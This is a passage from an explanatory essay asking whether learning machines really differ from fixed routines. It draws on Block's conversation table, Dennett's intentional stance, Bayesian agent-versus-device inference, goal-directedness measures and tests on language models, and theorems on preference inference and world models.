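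The learner starts with the left lever. If it wins, the left estimate rises to 0.6 and it pulls left again. If it now loses, the estimate falls to 0.3, which is still higher than the 0.2 for the right lever, so it pulls left a third time. But if the very first pull loses, the left estimate drops to 0.1 and the learner tries the right lever. A win there takes the right estimate to 0.6, and the learner stays. A loss takes it down to 0.1, level with the left, and the learner goes back to the left lever. Over three pulls, that gives seven possible histories:

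| Results so far | Next pull |
|---|---|
| None | Left |
| Win | Left |
| Loss | Right |
| Win, win | Left |
| Win, loss | Left |
| Loss, win | Right |
| Loss, loss | Left |

Suppose an engineer builds a second machine that contains only this table. It records its results and looks up the next pull, without keeping estimates or doing arithmetic. If the right lever always wins and the left always loses, both machines pull left, right, right and win twice. If the left lever always wins, both win three times. The learner seems to find out which lever wins, and the table machine makes the same pulls by following seven rules that the engineer wrote beforehand.

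Making the learner more sophisticated doesn't help. Wiener ranked machines by level. The lowest have a rigid policy, the next have a policy that improves with learning, and he saw no definite limit to the levels engineers could add. Mower C's designer could, for example, let it learn its own learning rate, but she would have to write a rule for adjusting that rate, and the rule would become part of U. However much of itself a machine can change, it starts with some rule for making the changes, so f still exists.

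The table does get long, though. There are 2 possible histories after one pull and 4 after two, and the number doubles with each pull. It grows much faster when there are more possible observations. Suppose mower C has four sensors, each of which reads yes or no. That makes 16 possible observations at every step, so there are 16¹⁰ sequences (about 10¹²) after 10 steps and about 10¹²⁰ after 100. A designer who wrote one row a second would need about 35,000 years for the ten-step histories alone, while C would finish its ten steps in ten seconds if it made one movement a second. C's own table of estimates needs only 48 cells, one for each pairing of the 16 observations with the three movements it can choose from.

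Nobody is going to write such a table, but the argument that learners are just routines depends only on f existing, and the designer determined f when she chose m₀, U and A.

### A table that holds conversations

In his 1981 philosophy article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a machine that works like the lever table but holds conversations. It is meant to pass the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. If the test lasts an hour, the number of conversations that could fit in that time is enormous but finite. A large and clever team of programmers lists all those in which one side's messages are sensible, perhaps by imagining what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.

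The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the conversations on its list that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second line. When the judge replies, the machine finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, picks one, types its fourth line, and so on. It will have a sensible answer to anything the judge might type. Yet Block says it has "the intelligence of a toaster", and that any intelligence it shows belongs to its programmers.

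Block was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever one hears. His machine has that capacity because it uses a table, but it is not intelligent, so whether behaviour is intelligent must depend partly on how a system produces it. The case against learners concludes that C is nothing more than a table because some table would behave exactly as C does. If Block is right, that doesn't follow, because two systems can behave identically and still differ in a way that matters. Aunt Bertha is not a table, even though there could be a table that behaves exactly as she does.

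Block argued for this last point. He thought that an intelligent creature's senses could register only a finite number of different stimuli in a finite time. Programmers could then, in principle, make a table of every sequence of stimuli that a person might meet, with a suitable response to each, and put it into a robot that would act like a person in every situation. Anyone who says that C merely follows routines because a table could reproduce its behaviour therefore has to say the same about people.

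*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, rejects his argument and holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not the nature of its internal processes, shows its lack of intelligence. Conversation is complicated enough to leave room for that dispute. The two-lever machines leave much less room, because the learner and the table do exactly the same thing for three pulls, so any fault in the table's behaviour is also in the learner's. Someone who judges by behaviour alone must say that both machines learn or that neither does. Separating them requires looking at how they work or where they came from.

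### Who worked out the responses?

A common reply is that whoever writes the table must already know the answers, whereas a learner has to find them out. This is true of Block's machine, because somebody had to think of every sentence it types. If it makes a clever pun, the programmers can say that their colleague Jones thought of it. Block contrasts this with a machine that has general mechanisms for learning and solving problems. He says that machine's intelligence would be its own, just as ours is our own even if our parents did a great deal to produce it.

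The reply is less accurate about the lever table. Its author doesn't need to know which lever pays. She only needs to decide what would be sensible after each possible run of results, and the levers supply the results. So the outcome depends on the world for the table as well as for the learner. The same is true of mower A, which turns round wherever the hedge is.

Whoever writes the table must settle the response to every history in advance. She could reason each one out, as Block's programmers do. She could also run the learner through all seven histories and copy down what it does, in which case the learning rule has produced every entry. Block even allows, as a bare logical possibility, that the conversations on his machine's tape came into existence without any programmers. The machine would work in the same way and would still not be intelligent. So the reply identifies a difference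 in who worked out the responses and when, and one cannot tell that from the finished table.

Authorship does matter to Samuel's claim that nothing comes out of a machine that has not been put in. The claim is true if he meant that a program's output follows from the program and its inputs, but the inputs to a learning checkers program include the games it has played, and the programmer doesn't decide how those go. It is false of his own program if he meant that the programmer already had each output in mind. Samuel wrote the rules for adjusting the weights, but if he had known which weights would beat him, he could have entered them at the start. A passage in Creative Computing (1977), an anthology from a computer magazine, draws the same distinction more generally. It says that a program is what enables a computer to learn, but that this doesn't limit the computer to its programmer's intelligence.

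Turing distinguished rules of conduct from laws of behaviour in reply to the argument that people can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. He used "rules of conduct" to mean precepts that one can act on, such as stopping at a red light, and "laws of behaviour" to mean laws of nature as they apply to a person's body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". A person may have few rules of conduct and still be subject to complete laws of behaviour. The function f is like a law of behaviour for mower C, because it fixes what C will do after any history, including that C will turn at the fence once it has learned that tall grass comes next. But C, unlike mower A, contains no rule about turning at fences. It follows only rules for updating estimates and choosing among them.

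The case against learners therefore depends heavily on counting a whole history as one situation. In that sense, no machine ever meets the same situation twice, because its history is longer the second time. Nothing could then respond differently to the same situation, so by the usual definition nothing could learn, including people. In the ordinary sense of "situation", tall grass ahead is the same situation for C on Monday and on Friday, and C's response to it can change.

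### Size and surprise

One could argue that the learner is different because its program is so short. C's designer writes a few lines and a table of 48 numbers, whereas the equivalent list of histories would have about 10¹²⁰ rows after 100 steps. Block considered a similar objection to his own machine. He supposed that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation takes about a hundred of them. That gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe.

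Block replied that this doesn't matter, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute such a claim. His opponents could add that an intelligent system must respond without needing resources that explode in this way. But that condition concerns what happens inside the system, so they would no longer be judging by behaviour alone. Block also doubted that the condition would work. If a system only has to delay the explosion for long enough, an improved version of his machine might manage it, and if it has to avoid the explosion altogether, people might fail too.

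Another problem with using shortness to identify learners is that mower A's program is also short. If A observes only whether something is pressing its bumper, a list of its possible histories after 100 steps would have about 10³⁰ rows, but a few lines of program cover them all. Lovelace's three cards also replaced a much longer list of operations, and nobody thinks they learned anything. A short description can be useful statistical evidence about what kind of process produced some behaviour, but here it distinguishes rules from lists, and mowers A and C both run on rules.

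The two machines seem to differ more sharply in how long they can keep going. The seven-entry table has no entry for the fourth pull, while the learner can keep using the same program. Block's machine has the same limit as the table, since its programmers need to know how long the test will last. Block answered that people have limits too, and that no human could pass a Turing test lasting five hundred years.

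Another, more direct answer for learning machines is that a real computer has finite memory. If C stores each of its 48 estimates in 32 bits, they can take about 10⁴⁶² combinations of values. An engineer could in principle make a table that gives the next movement and the next memory state for every complete state of C's memory and every observation. The table would be absurdly large, but it would cover every case however long C ran, so the learner's advantage is again that it is smaller.

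The designer may also not foresee what the machine will do. Turing said that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly. He thought that people who deny that machines can surprise anyone wrongly assume that a mind which learns a fact sees all its consequences at once, a mistake he considered especially common among philosophers and mathematicians. He also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often know very little about what was going on inside it. Wiener was more worried about this. He granted that people may in principle be able to understand the behaviour of any machine they build eventually, but pointed out that they may not understand it until long after it has done the damage.

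This matters to anyone who has to supervise a learner, but it doesn't distinguish learners from other machines. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-figure number with another number. He defied anyone to work out enough about the program from its answers to predict the next one, and he did not suggest that it learned anything. The two-lever learner does learn, at least by a generous definition, yet its designer can predict all seven of its responses with pencil and paper.

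The learner's designer can't predict which of the seven histories will occur, because that depends on the levers. But the author of the table can't either, and mower A's designer can't predict where a customer will leave a wheelbarrow. A designer can fail to foresee what will happen to her machine, or to work out how it will respond. Both problems tend to be greater with learners, but they also occur with machines that don't learn.

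### What remains in the seven-entry case

In the two-lever example, the table is no larger than the learning rule, and anyone can predict everything either machine would do. The same engineer could write both programs. If the two machines still differ, the difference cannot lie in their size or in how predictable they are, and it need not depend on who wrote each program.

The two machines do differ, and changing what counts as success shows how. Suppose the engineer alters the learner so that a loss scores 1 and a win scores 0. This reverses four of its seven responses. For example, it now tries the other lever after a win and stays after a loss. To get the same behaviour from the table machine, she would have to work out which four entries were now wrong and rewrite each one, because no entry depends on another or on a score. The learner's responses all come from two estimates, and every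 result changes one of them.

This is a difference in principle if Block is right that it matters how a machine produces its behaviour. It is a fairly modest difference, because it separates a learner from the table that imitates it but not from every machine with a fixed routine. A single mark on mower B's map, such as the one for the apple tree, changes every later route that would have crossed that square. B's designer didn't list those routes, just as C's designer didn't list what C should do after each possible morning's mowing.

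## Can an observer tell the two apart from behaviour?

Until the seven-entry table runs out, nobody can tell it from the two-lever learner by watching, but an engineer set up that case deliberately. Someone watching an unfamiliar mower can accept some uncertainty and ask which explanation makes its movements least surprising.

Daniel Dennett built a theory of goals on this sort of prediction. Someone who takes the **intentional stance** towards a thing treats it as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those wants. Taking the physical stance means predicting the thing's behaviour from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. In Dennett's view, people are justified in attributing goals to a thing when doing so helps them predict it.

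*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg, 2018) compares describing a system by its mechanism with describing it by its goals, using three examples. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola that a falling stone follows, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain it. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "start heating if it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The last example is a neural network from AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game go. The network can play well without searching ahead. Its goal can be described in six words, "it wants to win at go", whereas a mechanical description would be mostly a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

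AlphaGo gives reason to doubt that the intentional stance can separate learners from systems that follow fixed routines. Its network's weights came from training but don't change during a game. The stance helps predict its moves whether or not it is still learning.

The stance also needs some limit on which goals count. A **utility function** gives a number to each outcome or course of action, with higher numbers for the preferred ones. Suppose an observer credits mower A with a utility function that gives 1 to every movement its program makes and 0 to any other. Mower A maximises this function perfectly, even in a gravel car park. A stone also maximises a suitably chosen function. Such a function explains nothing, because the observer must already know the behaviour to write it down. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, point out that any measure of goal-directedness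 has to avoid this trivial result. It can do so by disallowing goals about the system's own actions or by penalising complicated goals.

### Agents and devices

Orseau and colleagues turned Dennett's two stances into a calculation. They describe a **device** by a mapping from inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". They describe an **agent** by the function it optimises, so an observer has to work out its actions from its goal and its surroundings. The calculation starts by giving the two descriptions equal odds. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives:

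probability of agent = P(moves | agent) / [P(moves | agent) + P(moves | device)]

Each term on the right is a weighted average over many particular agents or devices.

The experiment used a grid with walls and four coloured balloons, where a triangle could move up, down, left or right. A device could react only to its last move and to what was in the cell in front of it. With four possible moves in each of 24 situations, there were 4²⁴ possible sets of rules, or more than 10¹⁴. An agent had the goal of reaching one of the four balloons, and usually but not always made a best move towards it. The experimenters supplied the triangle's moves, so it had no program.

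Each score below is the negative natural logarithm of the moves' probability under one description. Lower is better, and a score lower by 1 means the moves were about 2.7 times as probable under that description.

| What the triangle did | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
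| Took 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Changed target part of the way along | 64.5 | 30.3 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

For the straight run to the magenta balloon, the odds in favour of an agent are more than 900 to 1. The slow trip to the blue balloon also counts as agent behaviour, because that balloon was so hard to reach that simple reactions were unlikely to produce even a clumsy approach.

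The last two rows show how much the result depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. The agent score of 30.3 comes from a calculation in which agents could change their goal. When each agent had to keep one goal throughout, the agent score was 92.1, and the same moves looked like a device's. For the random moves, the calculation gave a 92% probability of a device. A model that gave each direction a probability of one quarter would have scored 138.6, better than either description, but it was not one of the options.

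Orseau and colleagues also describe a more general version in which every computable mapping counts as a device, with less weight for longer programs. A program that works out the best moves towards a goal is itself a mapping from inputs to outputs, so an observer can redescribe any agent as a device by adding the planning procedure to its description. This lengthens the description by a fixed amount, so the evidence for an agent stops growing at some point, however long she watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But then almost everything may look like an agent, because the agent description is not penalised for its planning. To compensate, they propose a heavier penalty on complicated goals. Their experiments did not test this version.

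### Ten moves on a lawn

In a smaller, invented example, an observer watches an unfamiliar mower make ten moves on a lawn divided into squares. Each move can be in one of four directions. The mower goes between the flower beds to a patch of tall grass, along the only shortest route. The observer starts with three hypotheses, which she considers equally likely.

If the mower moves at random, the probability of these ten moves is 4⁻¹⁰, or about one in a million.

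If a mower is seeking the tall grass and makes the best move 90% of the time, the probability that an observer sees it make ten best moves in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. But the observer also has to specify which goals the mower might have. If it could be heading for any of four places on the lawn, and she considers them equally likely, the tall grass has a prior probability of one quarter.

If the designer stored this exact route in the mower, the mower was certain to make these moves. But she could have stored any of 4¹⁰ routes. Specifying a route takes 2 bits per move, or 20 bits for all ten, so this one starts with a weight of only 2⁻²⁰, again about one in a million.

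After ten moves, the goal-seeker has a weight of about 0.087, roughly 90,000 times the weight of each of the others. The stored route fits the moves perfectly, but its weight is exactly equal to that of chance, so the observer has gained nothing by choosing a route to match the moves she has just seen.

Now the owner lets the grass grow tall on the opposite side of the lawn and cuts the old patch. The mower starts from the same square, and again there is only one shortest route to the tall grass, ten moves long. The old route goes the wrong way at every step. A goal-seeker makes a wrong move 10% of the time, and the three wrong directions are equally likely, so each has a probability of 1/30.

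| Hypothesis | Starting weight | First lawn | New lawn: repeats old route | New lawn: goes to new patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | 4⁻¹⁰ | 4⁻¹⁰ | 4⁻¹⁰ |
| Goal-seeker | 1/4 | 0.35 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.35 |
| Stored route | 2⁻²⁰ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

To compare the hypotheses, she multiplies the numbers in each row, using only one of the last two columns. If the mower repeats its old route, the odds favour the stored-route hypothesis over the goal-seeking one by more than six billion to one. If the mower goes to the new patch, the stored-route hypothesis is ruled out.

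The observer could keep the hypothesis that the machine follows stored routines by supposing that the designer stored two routes and a rule for choosing between them. But describing these takes at least 40 bits, and each further lawn adds another 20. The goal-seeking hypothesis loses only about 1.5 bits of probability per lawn, so its lead grows each time the grass moves.

This is good evidence that the position of the tall grass affects where the mower goes, but not that the mower learned to go there. A designer could have written a program that measures the grass and plans the shortest route to the tallest patch, and a mower running it would behave the same way on both lawns.

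### One policy, several goals

Even an observer who knew what the mower would do on every possible lawn could not infer its goal from its behaviour alone, according to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017). The paper is about using inverse reinforcement learning to work out what people want from what they do. People often fail to do what would get them what they want, so anyone who infers their goals from their behaviour also has to guess how competent they are.

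Armstrong and Mindermann treat a policy as the product of two parts. One is a reward function, which represents the goal. The other is a **planner**, which turns any reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy. A mower that reliably finds and cuts tall grass could have any of these combinations:

- a competent planner, and a reward for short grass
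- an indifferent planner, which produces the same policy whatever the reward, and a reward of zero for everything
- a planner that takes whatever pays most at once, and a reward of 1 for each movement the mower in fact makes
- a perverse planner, which does as badly as it can by its reward function, and a reward for long grass

All four combinations produce the same movements on every lawn, so moving the grass again won't help.

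Choosing the simplest combination of planner and reward function doesn't let an observer distinguish a mower that wants short grass from one that wants long grass and is extraordinarily bad at getting it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. Running the planner on the reward function produces the policy, so no combination can be much simpler than the policy itself. The indifferent planner with zero reward is close to this minimum, because it needs only a description of the policy and a few extra lines. So is the planner that gets 1 for whatever it does. The perverse planner is also hardly more complicated than the competent one, since it only needs a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward function.

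They also argue that for people, the sensible combination is more complicated than these degenerate ones, because it has to quantify every bias. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which decisions are irrational. This claim about complexity is a conjecture supported by examples, not a proof. It is less plausible for a mower that cuts grass well, because the mower's sensible combination may be about as simple as any other. The observer then couldn't use simplicity to choose between them, and still wouldn't know what the mower wants.

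The result is strong because the observer already knows the environment and the whole policy, so more data could not help her. The policy is deterministic and depends only on the current state, though that state can include the whole history. The result also needs a reasonable programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, because someone could invent a language in which the sensible combination was the shortest. Taking running time into account as well does not remove the problem.

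The argument relies mainly on the assumption that any function from rewards to policies counts as a planner. Armstrong and Mindermann say that an answer requires "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely or what roughly rational behaviour looks like. These cannot come from observation alone. People must share many of them, since they often agree about what somebody wants. With enough such assumptions, experiments can reveal a system's goal. As Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Amin and Singh proved in 2016 that an observer who can design the environments can in principle identify a goal. This requires the system to see everything relevant, act optimally and generalise perfectly.

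The ten-move example also relied on assumptions of this kind, namely that a goal-seeker makes the best move 90% of the time and wants to reach one of four places. These are fairly safe for a mower, because few companies sell machines designed to fail, but much less safe for people. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who has a strong poker hand against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confident manner that his hand is better. Watching her play when she knew Bob's hand could reveal her goal only to someone who already assumes that she is reasonably good at getting what she wants.

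### How goal-directed is it?

An observer who accepts some such assumptions can estimate how goal-directed a system is instead of seeking a yes-or-no answer. MacDermott and colleagues use a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which is how much better one can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

Their first example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, with equal probability. The mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. To find its score for the goal of getting the cheese, one considers every level of success from never to always, and assumes that the mouse is otherwise as random as possible. The level that predicts best is naturally 80%. The average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choice is:

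0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50

Guessing gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the score is −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible for a single choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure treats consistent failure as equally unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such a mouse a negative score instead.

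They also tested the measure on a grid of 4 by 10 squares, where the system had to reach a goal in one corner without being blown over a cliff. When the goal was a single square, the best policy scored 37.8 for the reward it was optimising. With two, three and four goal squares, the scores were 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9. Reaching an easier goal is generally weaker evidence of aiming at it. When they had an algorithm search for the goal that best explained the behaviour, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The best policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so it seemed to be pursuing a narrower goal than the one it was optimising.

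If the observer includes the system's own actions among the things it might care about, any policy without randomness gets the maximum MEG score for the trivial goal of doing what it does. The conditions she chooses can also mislead her. On a lawn of evenly tall grass, mower A would probably score quite well for the goal of short grass, since driving in strips is a good way to cut it. She would need a patchy lawn to discover that the height of the grass makes no difference to where A drives. MacDermott and colleagues accept that their measure describes behaviour only under the conditions observed, and suggest testing systems under altered conditions as future work.

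One of their theorems bears on whose goal a mower serves. Suppose the mower's movements can affect the owner's satisfaction only through the height of the grass. Then the mower must score at least as high for some goal about the grass as for any goal about her satisfaction.

### Tests on language models

A large language model gets its task from a prompt, so the experimenter knows which goal to look for. But if the model fails, she can't immediately tell whether it lacked the ability or did not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing a model's result with what it could have achieved:

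goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

Suppose that a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. If random pairs average 15 cm, its measuring ability would allow 18 cm and it manages 17 cm, its score is 2/3. (These heights are only for illustration.)

In the experiments, models could measure a block as often as they liked, with an error of about 10% each time. Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately, simulated how well a model would do if it used all its abilities fully, and then gave it the whole task. They used three to five blocks and eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, which newer models have since overtaken. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was a step in a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably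 measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built a poor pair of towers. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough to make it use its abilities fully.

The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. But the score measures only how far a model pursues the goal in the prompt. A model that had learned in training to keep its answers short might score badly because it was pursuing that other goal well.

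Arghal and colleagues had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, navigate mazes that were shown to it in full. They then reflected or rotated the mazes, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to its performance. This is strong evidence that the model was not following a stored route, and fairly good evidence that it was responding to where the goal was.

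Arghal and colleagues also put keys in some mazes. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. In another set of mazes, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model picked up that key in about two-thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the model was pursuing the goal in its prompt while also following a habit from training, and the habit showed only when the key was useless.

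A wrong move can also be a sensible one based on a false belief. Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct a map of the maze from the model's internal activity. On average, about 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real maze were right on the reconstructed map. An observer who saw only the moves would have counted these as errors too. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that behavioural measures work poorly when goals are coarse or underspecified, or when several agents interact.

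### Memory and changing rules

None of these measures shows whether a system is still learning. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (Kagan, Earp and colleagues, 2025) gives a classification that comes closer to the difference between mowers A and C. Class I systems react to their present input and have no memory. Class II systems have a memory but combine it with new input by a fixed rule. In Class III systems, the system's own activity changes the rule. Kagan and colleagues hold that only Class III systems can be agents, though being in Class III is not enough.

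Mower A is close to Class I, since it remembers only how far through a turn it is. B has a map, so it belongs in Class II, and C seems to belong in Class III. An observer can show that a machine is not in Class I by giving it the same input twice and getting different responses, as would happen with B at the apple tree.

Separating Class II from Class III is much harder. C's learning rule never changes, so C belongs in Class II if its table of estimates counts as memory rather than as part of the rule. C behaves the same way under either description. Even thermostats are hard to classify. Kagan and colleagues list the classical on/off kind under Class I but the "bang-bang" kind, which also switches fully on or off, under Class II.

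They don't expect behaviour to settle such questions. The best poker player at the table can lose through bad luck, and she is the best because of how she would have done with other cards. This is a good objection to judging a system by a single performance, but a weaker one when an experimenter can test the system again under different conditions.

### Crossing the wires

An experimenter can do more than move the grass. Suppose a careless repairer crosses two wires in each of four mowers, so that the command to switch the blade on switches it off, and vice versa. The four mowers are A; a planner whose designer programmed it to find the tallest grass and drive over it; C, with its learning algorithm still running; and a copy of C whose learning algorithm was switched off after training.

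| Mower | Tall grass moved | Blade wires crossed |
|---|---|---|
| A | Drives the same strips | Drives the same strips, cuts nothing |
| Planner | Drives to the new patch | Drives to tall grass, cuts nothing |
| C, learning off | Cuts the new patch when it meets it | Drives over tall grass, cuts nothing |
| C, learning on | Cuts the new patch when it meets it | Cuts nothing at first, then recovers |

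One can work out roughly how long C would take. Suppose its estimates for tall grass are 5.8 for driving with the blade on, 2.5 for turning and 0.5 for driving with the blade off. With a learning rate of 0.25, each movement that earns nothing reduces the estimate for that movement by a quarter. If we count only immediate rewards and ignore random picks, C needs nine unrewarded passes and six unrewarded turns before "blade off" has the highest estimate. It then tries that command, cuts six centimetres and carries on mowing.

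Moving the grass separates A from the other three, and crossing the wires separates the mower that is still learning from the rest. The two tests detect different things. The planner would score well on most measures of goal-directedness but never recover from the crossed wires. For its first few passes, C would behave much as a person does from habit. Everitt and colleagues note that psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour partly by whether the behaviour is sensitive to the value of its outcome. Someone who watched only those passes would group C with the machines that don't learn.

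Recovery does not prove learning either. A designer who had met this fault before might have written a rule that swaps the two blade commands if the grass is still tall after a pass. Her mower would recover after one pass, well ahead of C. The experimenter could try a series of stranger faults, and each recovery would make a prepared response less likely, though a large enough lookup table could in principle contain a response for every test. The most informative test is a change the designer did not provide for, and the experimenter has to know something about the mower's design to choose one.

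## Do inner structure and causal history separate them?

An engineer who can open a mower and read its program can see how it picks each movement, so she doesn't need to invent strange lawns and faults to test it. She can also ask how it came to work that way, and what it would have become if the world had been different. Criteria based on inner structure sort the mowers differently from criteria based on causal history.

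### Situation-action machines and choice machines

In *Good and Real* (2006), the computer scientist Gary Drescher contrasts two designs. A **situation-action machine** contains rules of the form "in this situation, do that". A **choice machine** predicts the consequences of each action it could take and picks the action with the best consequences. Mower A is a situation-action machine. The planner from the crossed-wires test is a choice machine if it compares several routes by calculating how much grass it would cut on each.

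In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Drescher argued, against a common view, that a machine can choose even if its program fixes its every move. He imagined a computer-generated world in which an agent stands between some fruit and a cliff. The program settles everything in advance. The agent still calculates that one direction would bring it fruit and the other a fall, and it goes towards the fruit because of that calculation. In Drescher's view, the agent makes a choice even though the outcome was already settled, just as a computer adds up a list of numbers even though the total was already settled.

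This also weakens the case against learners. The function f determines what mower C will do after any history, but something inside C may still work things out.

Whether C is a choice machine is less clear. It compares options, since its table holds a number for each movement and C usually picks the highest. But the 3.0 for driving forward with the blade on doesn't predict how tall the grass will be afterwards or where C will end up. Engineers call a learner like this **model-free**. Suppose the owner wants a hay meadow and changes the reward to favour long grass. A planner that predicts what its blade will do can immediately work out that it should leave the blade off, but C will keep mowing until the new rewards have gradually lowered its old estimates far enough.

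An engineer could also look up the best movement for each of the 16 possible observations in C's finished table and write them down as 16 rules. A mower with only those rules would be a situation-action machine, yet it would behave exactly as C does when C's learning and random picks are switched off.

Drescher's criterion, like Block's argument about his conversation machine, concerns how a machine arrives at its behaviour. A commenter on *Decision Theory: An Outline of Some Upcoming Posts* saw no real distinction between the two kinds of machine, arguing that an agent is only a highly compressed version of something equivalent to a look-up table. That is correct about behaviour, but it doesn't address how the machine produces that behaviour.

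A more serious difficulty is that the form of a choice machine is easy to fake. A programmer could build the trivial utility function into mower A, assigning a 1 to whichever movement its old program would have made, and have it pick the movement with the highest number. The mower would then compare options but drive exactly as before, because the numbers would not depend on what the movements would do to the lawn. A real choice machine has to predict those effects, so it needs some model of the world.

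### Must a capable machine contain a model of the world?

In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that machines could behave intelligently just by reacting to the world, without representing it. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that a machine that can achieve a wide enough range of goals must have a model of the world.

They define a **world model** as an estimate, with limited error, of how likely each action is to lead from one state of the world to another. Other researchers use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning surprisingly ambiguous.

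The theorem assumes a world with a finite number of states, in which any state can be reached from any other. The probabilities of moving between states under each action never change. The agent has at least two actions and observes the whole state. Its actions depend only on the goal it is given and the history so far. A goal can consist of several steps in order, such as reaching the shed, then the gate, then the charging station, and can include alternatives. Its depth is the number of steps. The agent must also be competent, meaning that for every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance.

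The proof works by giving the agent tasks and observing its choices. Suppose a mower accepts instructions and manages to drive forward from a certain muddy square 70% of the time. An investigator who doesn't know this figure tells the mower to try the muddy square ten times, coming back after each try, and to achieve either more than r successes or at most r. She words the task so that the mower's actions reveal which result it is aiming for.

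If r is 6, a competent mower chooses "more than six", which has a probability of about 0.65. If r is 7, "more than seven" has a probability of only 0.38, so the mower chooses "at most seven". She can infer from this switch that the chance of success is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With a hundred tries, she could narrow the range to between about 0.694 and 0.704.

A less than perfect mower may switch at the wrong point, which makes the estimate less precise. If p is the true probability, Richens and colleagues show that the error is at most:

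√[2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

For the muddy square, a mower that always achieves at least 90% of the best possible chance gives an error of at most 0.22 at depth 11 and 0.07 at depth 101. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, however, the same mower's error at depth 101 could be nearly five times the true probability, so even quite a good agent doesn't need to have learned about it.

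An agent that only has to achieve its goals with its next action doesn't need a world model. It has to pick the action most likely to work, which can be the same action whether it works 60% or 90% of the time. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can extract a useful estimate of these probabilities from such an agent, even a perfect one.

They also tried a version of the method on agents trained in a random artificial world with 20 states and five actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's condition. The extracted models were still fairly accurate on average, and improved as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that don't observe everything, and shows that less general agents also contain enough information for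 a model.

Neither mower A nor mower C takes instructions, so the theorem doesn't apply to either. But it could apply to a machine with only fixed routines. Suppose a designer knew every probability on a small lawn and wrote a table with a movement for every goal and history that might come up. The investigator could extract a world model from that table just as she could from a learner. Richens and colleagues write that a general agent must have "learned" its model, but their proof uses only the agent's policy, and in this case the designer did the learning. Barring extraordinary luck, the theorem rules out a generally competent machine that has learned nothing and whose designer knew nothing about the world.

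So the theorem can't distinguish two machines with the same policy, even though it seems to be about inner structure. Richens and colleagues also point out that it doesn't show that an agent uses its model for planning, which Drescher's criterion requires. Testing that requires looking inside the machine. Researchers who study the internals of neural networks change a representation and check whether the network behaves as if the world had changed. Similarly, an engineer could mark a bare patch on the planner's map as tall grass and see whether the planner drives there.

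The theorem at least requires more than an older, often cited one. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby claimed to show that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and colleagues object that the proof shows only that such a controller responds in a fixed way to each state, and that the response could be the same in every state. By that standard, a mower that only drove forward could count as a model of the garden.

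### An agent would act differently in a different world

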